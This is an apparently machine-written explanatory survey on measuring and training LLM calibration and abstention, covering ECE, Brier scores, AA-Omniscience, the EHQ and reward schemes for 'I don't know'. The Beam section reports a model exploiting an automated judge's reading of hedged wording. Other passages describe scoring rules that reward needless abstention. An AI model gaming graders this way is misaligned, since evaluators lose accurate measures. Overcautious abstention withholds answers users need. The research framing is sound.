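A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is hard to test because, unlike a stated confidence of 70%, it doesn't specify how often the answer should be right. Researchers obtain a numerical confidence by asking the model for one, reading the probabilities it gives to its own words, or repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

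### Where a confidence figure comes from

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked models a question and then, in a separate turn, asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. This method works even with commercial models whose internals are private. But the model generates the number as text, like any other answer, and it may not mean what the researchers intended. Şenol and colleagues told models to report 0 if they had given no factual answer. The fourteen models varied widely in how often they did this, from 7% to 80% of their abstentions. When Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet broke the rule, they mostly reported figures such as 95% to 98%, perhaps because they were confident that abstaining was right.

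Researchers with access to token probabilities can estimate a model's confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If a model gives "September" a probability of 0.5 and then "30" a probability of 0.6, "September 30" has a probability of 0.3. If "30 September" has a probability of 0.1, the model's confidence in the date should be at least 0.4, because both answers mean the same thing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that open-ended answers have no single natural probability, so researchers have to choose a substitute, and the choice affects the result. Post-training can also weaken the link between these probabilities and accuracy, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

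Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording because researchers can group answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers give 1958, two give 1959 and one gives 1961, the model's confidence in 1958 is 70%. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers by adding up −p·log₂ p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. In this example it is 1.16 bits, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed.

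Repeated sampling exposes guesses like DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but not errors that a model makes every time. It also requires some randomness in how the model picks its words. Şenol and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. A model then gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating the question would make even a guess look certain.

### One model, ten questions

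Suppose a model answers six questions on a common topic and four on a rare one, and states either 80% or 60% confidence in each answer.

| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 common | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 1 rare | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 common | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 rare | 60% | 1 | 2 |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

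ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|

Here, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The model gets four of the five answers at 80% confidence right, and three of the five at 60%. Accuracy matches confidence in both bins, so the ECE is 0 and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

On the rare topic alone, the only answer given with 80% confidence is wrong, a gap of 0.8. One of the three answers given with 60% confidence is right, a gap of 0.267. The ECE for this topic is therefore (1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.267)/4 = 0.40. The model is too confident about the rare topic and not confident enough about the common one, and these errors cancel out in the overall figure.

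The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, c, and the result, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N)·Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 80% adds 0.04 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.64. The average score is 0.20 for all ten questions and 0.38 for the rare ones. A model that always reported 50% would score 0.25, so this model's confidence on the rare topic is worse than no information.

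The AUROC, used earlier to judge probes, here compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer in 3, and the two are tied in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21 = 0.62.

The remaining pair of measures describes what happens if the model answers only when it is confident enough:

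answer rate = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

With a threshold of 70%, the model answers the five questions on which it is 80% confident and gets one wrong. Its answer rate falls from 100% to 50% and its selective risk from 30% to 20%.

| Measure | All ten | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 100% | 25% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 73% | 65% |
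| ECE | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | Undefined (no wrong answers) | 0.33 |
| Answer rate at a 70% threshold | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 20% | 0% | 100% |

On the rare topic, the threshold raises the selective risk because the only answer that passes it is wrong. A real test would need far more than four questions, but the same cancellation can happen with thousands, especially if most concern common subjects.

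ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a model gets all five of its answers at 80% confidence right, but only two of its five answers at 60%, its ECE is 0.20 with a separate bin for each confidence level. With a single bin for all ten answers, the ECE is 0, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%. The Brier score doesn't use bins, and lower scores are better. If a model's true chance of being right is q and it reports c, its expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest when c equals q.

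Researchers usually calculate calibration only on the questions a model answered, so a model that answers only when it is sure will tend to look well calibrated. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* concludes that calibration figures for different models are strictly comparable only when the models answer the same share of questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Many benchmarks record whether a model answers or abstains, rather than collecting a confidence figure. A prominent example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics.

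GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law had several possible answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It removed a question about when someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of a particular web page rather than Python.

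Models answer without search tools or documents. They are told to give just the answer and to make it clear if they don't know, since that is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

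If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, deducts one point for an error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

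This makes the rate easy to misread. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defined it as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which would always be 100%. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it has 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 abstentions. Its rate rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though it makes no more errors than before.

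The benchmark is also limited as a test of thin knowledge. Its published scores don't separate difficult questions about rarely documented facts from questions that are difficult for other reasons. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Results by domain help a little. In the 2025 test, Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall, so a user who saw only its overall rank would have underestimated it in that domain.

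### A year of results

At the benchmark's launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave more correct answers than Claude, but also more wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead despite a hallucination rate above 81%, because it knew enough correct answers to outweigh its wrong guesses.

Later models mostly improved by knowing more. In April 2026, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The Decoder took the rise to mean that Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain. That may be right, but some of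 the rise could also come from Opus 5 knowing the answers to questions on which Opus 4.8 had abstained.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns against directly comparing scores between versions.

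Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so 12% of its responses were wrong. In total, 21% were not correct, a figure that also includes questions it didn't answer. Its hallucination rate, the share of those 21% that were wrong answers, should therefore be about 12/21, or 57%. Both scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus gives 49%, close to the 48% in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

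The table compares six results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the share of wrong answers is calculated throughout.

| Model | Version and date | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
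| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1, final results | 67% | 24% | about 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The Fable 5.1 figures come from the final leaderboard for version 1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which GPT-6 Astra narrowly led with a net score of 44. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, so an easier test is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's higher score. Either way, the leading models have clearly improved since 2025 and now give far more right answers than wrong ones. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

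Fable's scores may also reflect answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 routed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, and the Fable 5.2 results include a fallback too.

### Why a tiny model can have a low hallucination rate

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On version 1, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

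A model can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining on nearly everything. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical small model, a program that always abstains, and Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right, so its row assumes exactly 45%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
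|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45% | 2.3% | 52.7% | 4.2% | 43 | 5% |
| Imagined small model | 5% | 8% | 87% | 8% | −3 | 62% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | None |

Selective risk here excludes partially correct answers. The small model has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but most of its answers are false. Carbon's low rate is more impressive because it also answers many questions correctly. Voss describes Carbon as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, but Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of them.

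Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall score out of 100. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Fable 5.2 would get 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for its hallucination rate, or 10 in total. A program that always abstained would get 5 because its hallucination rate would be zero.

### Leaderboards with more than one penalty

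An always-abstaining program would also have ranked fourth of the 37 entries on net score in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error. No single penalty suits every use, though, so *The Missing "I Don't Know"* proposes that leaderboards publish scores at many penalties. It applies two of them to older published results on SimpleQA:

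| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first among the models, although it answered only a quarter of the questions. A program that always abstains, and so scores zero, scored higher than all of them. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the confidence threshold implied by the penalty. For o1-preview this accuracy was 47%, just short of the 50% that a penalty of 1 requires.

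The choice of penalty can also reverse the order of the newest models. At a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 and Carbon at least 38. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would fall to −29, while Carbon would still score at least 24. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice when a user can tolerate some errors, and Carbon when an error is very costly. (Both models might abstain more if the prompt stated the larger penalty.)

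Under the proposal, leaderboards would also report abstention rates and calibration, and break results down by question type and group. This matters for thinly covered subjects. If a model often abstains on medical questions in Swahili, a scoring rule that rewards abstention may make it look careful, even though Swahili speakers get fewer answers. Reporting its accuracy on the questions it did answer, at matched difficulty, would help show whether it abstains from lack of knowledge or needless caution.

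### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol and colleagues combine abstention and stated confidence in the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ). Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups:

| Type of question | What the model lacks |
|---|---|
| Invented people, places, works and ideas | Any true answer |
| Events after the model's training cutoff | Training text about the event |
| Real but very obscure facts | Probably much training text about the fact |
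| Questions about a supplied document | The value asked for, which the researchers have blacked out |

Software sorts each reply into one of four categories: an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong one. Three scores follow:

restraint = (abstentions + hedged answers) / all replies

avoidance of false claims = 1 − unhedged wrong answers / all replies

calibration = 1 − ECE of the unhedged answers

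The EHQ is their weighted average:

EHQ = 0.30·restraint + 0.45·avoidance + 0.25·calibration

The researchers tested 14 models in August 2026, with reasoning switched off. The table gives results for six of them.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of false claims | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
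| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Models that abstained more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained the most, but its confidence in the answers it did give was only moderately accurate. GPT-5.4-mini rarely abstained, yet it had the second-best calibration of the 14 models. The correlation between abstention and calibration was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so a fairly strong link is still possible. Even so, a model's tendency to abstain is a poor substitute for measuring its calibration.

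Performance also depended on the type of question. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented subjects but first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented subjects and eleventh on the documents. When the researchers restored the missing values, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so their low scores elsewhere didn't come from an inability to read a document and report a fact.

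The EHQ formula scores abstaining above answering correctly, which is a flaw for the obscure facts because the models gave correct, unhedged answers to 23.6% of those questions. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention scores 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, while a correct answer scores only 0.45 because it doesn't count as restraint. A model could therefore raise its score by declining to answer questions it could get right. A hedged answer about an invented person also scores the full 0.75, even if everything in it is false. The three separate scores are more informative than the EHQ itself.

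### How measurements go wrong

Any of these scores can mislead if the answer key is wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. SimpleQA also contained faulty questions, which is partly why Google researchers made SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The problem may be worse for obscure subjects, because fewer sources are available to check answers against.

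Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key for AA-Omniscience version 1.1 were wrong, and Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly. A quarter of the answers marked as errors would then be correct, and the model's real hallucination rate would be 9/18, or 50%, instead of 12/21, or 57%.

Automated graders add their own errors. Two people who independently sorted 560 of the EHQ replies agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated grader's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, and it recognized hedges especially poorly. It understated restraint by 0.14 on average, but by less for Claude models than for the others. With the human labels, Claude models still took the top four places, but in a different order.

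Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. But some examples in its instructions conflict. For a reference answer of $100 million, "100.2 million" counts as correct, but for $28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. Another example accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 meters. Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader, and it reported that an August upgrade to its graders slightly raised scores on its overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A small rise in a score over time may therefore come from a change in the grader.

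A model can also do well because it has seen the questions. This is especially a problem for rare facts, because publishing a benchmark adds text about them to the web. To detect this, Artificial Analysis compares results on public and private questions. When version 1.1 launched, the scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets. The public set was new, so this mostly confirms that the sets are equally difficult. A gap that appeared later would suggest that models had seen the public questions. The original questions could also favor or penalize particular models, because GPT-5 wrote them and the developers used several labs' models to check that they were hard enough.

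Finally, AA-Omniscience gives no credit for partial knowledge. A partially correct answer adds nothing to the net score, just like an abstention, while a wrong one loses a point. The earlier model, which is 30% sure of September 30 and 90% sure of autumn, would lose points on average by giving the exact date. Answering "autumn" would have an expected score of −0.1 even if the grader accepted it as partially correct, so the model would do best to abstain. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that knows the season from one that knows nothing. Hedged answers can also go uncredited, because the grading instructions count a reply as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know but offers two possible names, one of them right.

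### Testing one thinly covered subject

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to know whether a model is reliable on rare bacteria. General leaderboards can't show this, so the laboratory needs its own test. It could write 200 questions about rare species and 200 about well-known ones, using document counts or page views to decide which are rare. Both groups should include the same kinds of question, such as whether a species needs oxygen, so that the groups are similarly difficult. Specialists should check each answer against two independent sources and keep the questions private.

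The test should also include invented species. *Gauge Knowledge*, from the German infection research center Helmholtz HZI, describes asking a model the same few questions about many invented microbes, changing only the name. The names vary in how realistic they look, and the researchers record whether the model gives details, hedges or admits that it has no information. An obviously fake name would make the model seem more careful than it is.

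The laboratory should turn off search and allow the model to abstain. After each answer, it should ask for a confidence figure in a separate turn. It should also repeat each question about ten times, with some randomness, to see whether the answers agree. It should then start new conversations and ask for a best guess on the questions where the model abstained. If many of these guesses are right, the model was too cautious. For questions the model got wrong, the laboratory can add the relevant passage to the prompt. If the model still fails, the problem is not just missing knowledge.

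Two people should label the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They should use separate labels for right answers, wrong answers, true but general answers, abstentions and policy refusals, and record hedges separately. An automated grader can take over once its labels agree with theirs on a large sample of replies about both rare and common species.

The laboratory should calculate every measure separately for each group. Suppose the model answers 120 of the 200 questions about rare species, with an average confidence of 85%, and gets 72 right. Its answer rate is 60% and its selective risk is 40%, give or take 9 points for a sample of this size. It is overconfident by 25 points. If it then guesses on the other 80 questions and gets only 8 right, most of its abstentions were justified.

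Whether the model is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong identification does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model's score on the rare species is 72 − 3 × 48 = −72, and the laboratory would be better off without its answers. If the laboratory confirms every identification with another test, an error might do only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The score would then be 72 − 0.25 × 48 = 60, and the model would be worth using.

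## Experiments that reward or train models to admit ignorance

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B seemed to have similar knowledge of random Wikidata subjects, yet Llama declined to answer about twelve times as often. Differences like this probably come largely from post-training. A model may learn to guess if its training examples pair unfamiliar questions with specific answers, or to abstain if they pair those questions with "I don't know".

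### Copying the response to unfamiliar questions

When a training question concerns something a model already knows, the model can learn to give the right answer. When it doesn't, the model can still reduce its training error by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that the model later falls back on those responses whenever a question is unfamiliar. They tested this idea on Llama 2 7B.

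In one experiment, the target answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. A copy trained with all four letters in equal numbers moved toward an even split among the four.

On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same proportion of "I don't know" answers assigned to random questions, and its abstentions did not depend on familiarity, so the effect came from which questions had that label.

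Kang and colleagues also trained models with rewards. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and earned 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed in the first version and increasingly abstained in the second.

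In a study of invented citations, Naboulsi called for an experiment that changes the reward during training. This experiment does that, and it shows that rewards can cause guessing, at least on short questions in a small model. It does not show how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from rewards.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining may also encourage it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about facts it knew and facts it didn't. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts.

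The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Training on them did little harm if it stopped early, but much more once the model had memorized them. The accuracy of a version trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on separate test questions whose answers the original model reliably knew.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) confirms the damage but describes it as forgetting. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

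*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which could displace the right ones. A model that has learned to guess and one that has lost access to old facts both give wrong answers, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which has happened.

Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" prevents much of the harm. When the training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabeled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, while right answers fell from 43 to about 36.

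### Too much abstention on new kinds of questions

A model trained to abstain on one set of questions may abstain too often on others. An and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with R-Tuning, a common method that keeps the answers the model gets right and replaces the others with "I don't know". They measured helpfulness with a score that combines how many known questions the model still answers correctly and how many of its answers are right.

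On science exam questions, which were not part of the training, helpfulness was 83.3 when the researchers told the original model to abstain if uncertain, and 69.9 after R-Tuning. On questions from a search engine, the scores were 61.4 with the prompt and 47.0 after R-Tuning. Leaving ambiguous questions out of the training data raised the R-Tuning scores to 81.9 and 54.0. R-Tuning didn't lower helpfulness for every model, and it raised Qwen3 8B's score on the science questions from 81.8 to 86.5.

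### How Beam learned when to abstain

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this training in Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters. Its developers generated short factual questions from documents in its pretraining collection, such as who invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler, a Texas newspaperman). Beam had to answer using only the knowledge stored in its parameters.

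Beam rarely abstained at first, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. The developers therefore began with supervised examples, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. To gauge which facts the model could recall, they had an earlier version of Beam attempt each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort. They took abstentions from questions on which it mostly abstained and otherwise answered wrongly, and correct answers from questions on which it was mostly right and otherwise abstained.

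In reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If Beam answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts and wrongly in the rest, it earns 0.30 points on average, but would earn 0.50 by abstaining. The training method compares each attempt with the average for other attempts at the same question, so if Beam never abstains, there is no abstention to reinforce.

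Now suppose the supervised examples have taught Beam to abstain in half of its attempts, and it is still right 30% of the time when it answers. Over 20 attempts, its average reward is (3 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/20 = 0.40.

| Result | Attempts | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Abstained | 10 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Wrong | 7 | 0 | −0.40 |

The differences add up to −1.0 for the ten answers and +1.0 for the ten abstentions, so training pushes Beam toward abstaining on this question. If 70% of its answers were right, the average would be 0.60 and each abstention would score 0.10 below it, so training would push Beam toward answering. The threshold is 50% of answers being right, the same as with a one-point penalty for errors.

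The developers first tried five reward levels, which ranked confident right answers above hedged right ones and hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones. Beam learned to exploit the automated judge, which inferred confidence from the wording. The developers then switched to three levels and counted a hedged answer as an abstention, worth 0.5 points whether it was right or wrong. This removed the loophole, but Beam earned no extra reward for making a hedged guess accurate. The new scheme also had no separate level for an answer that is true but not specific.

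As training continued, Beam made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on questions whose answers it already knew stayed roughly stable. Reflection concludes that the training changed when Beam answered but did not teach it new facts. Reinforcement learning also made longer reasoning less likely to turn abstentions into wrong answers. Of the questions on which Beam abstained at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before the training and 12% afterward.

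This is good evidence that a large model can learn to abstain selectively. But these questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks, and there is no version trained on the other 97% alone for comparison, so some of the change could come from other training. The released model also combines this version of Beam with another trained mainly for coding and other technical tasks. Reflection warns that a single score can make it unclear whether a model makes few errors or gives few answers, yet its comparison with other models on AA-Omniscience gives only the net score, 10.8 for Beam and 22.6 for GLM 5.3.

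### When a model learns to abstain on everything

Beam's reward sets the same 50% confidence threshold for every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead suggests matching the penalty for errors to the stakes, such as 1 point for homework help and 100 points for medical diagnosis. The 100-point penalty would require 99% confidence.

A model trained with such rewards may not learn the intended threshold for abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that right-or-wrong rewards soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while a three-level reward preserved it. But three-level rewards can lead to the abstention trap, which *KARL* traces to questions on which all of a model's attempts are either wrong or abstentions. These questions have the most influence on how the model learns to abstain, and abstaining on them always gets an above-average reward.

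Lowering the reward for abstaining may not help, because the training method usually divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's rescaled advantage is 2.65 whether it earned 0.5 points more than an error or only 0.01. If the model eventually abstains in every attempt, all the rewards are equal and training no longer pushes it back toward answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse. Beam's developers reduced the risk by choosing questions on which the model's attempts had different results, taking equal numbers from each of five ranges of average reward.

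Training doesn't always make a model abstain on everything, even when doing so would earn a perfect score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a full point for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and nothing for an error. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set that includes many rare subjects, and on 27.5% of graduate-level science questions. According to the paper, keeping confident answers and abstaining on the rest was the smallest change that would raise the reward.

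The size of the reward for abstaining can matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Training fixes one level of caution, whereas the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose would allow a different level for each question. These rubrics work only if models adjust to the threshold they are given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models from three stages of post-training. The prompts told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold, and some added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained.

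| Model | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | 50%, with added line | 90%, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B (tested separately) | 7% | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B (tested separately) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Adding one line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. Without the line, the 12 models on average abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. One version was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

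These models might have lacked a usable estimate of their chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but neither adjusted much when deciding about its own answers without a stated probability (see table).

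Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some cases. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if this probability was above the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than answering no questions. A confidence estimate fitted on common subjects may therefore be unreliable on rare ones.

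Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, but it answered only 17%. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" still raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from about 5% to 93%.

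These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, though not enough. In open-rubric evaluations, a high abstention rate at one threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule. Evaluators should ask the same questions at several thresholds, keep the wording otherwise identical, and check whether individual decisions are consistent.

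### Prompts that announce payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a more detailed prompt that asks for a confidence figure, states payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention, and lists principles such as truthfulness and humility. If a model abstains, the researchers ask for its best guess.

The table gives results for GPT-5 mini per 100 PopQA questions, calculated from the published rates. For the confidence cutoff row, the researchers kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence and chose the cutoff so that the number of answers matched I-CALM's.

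| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points under the announced payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 | −5 |
| Told to answer "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 45 |
| Confidence cutoff | 38 | 18 | 44 | 37 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 34 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

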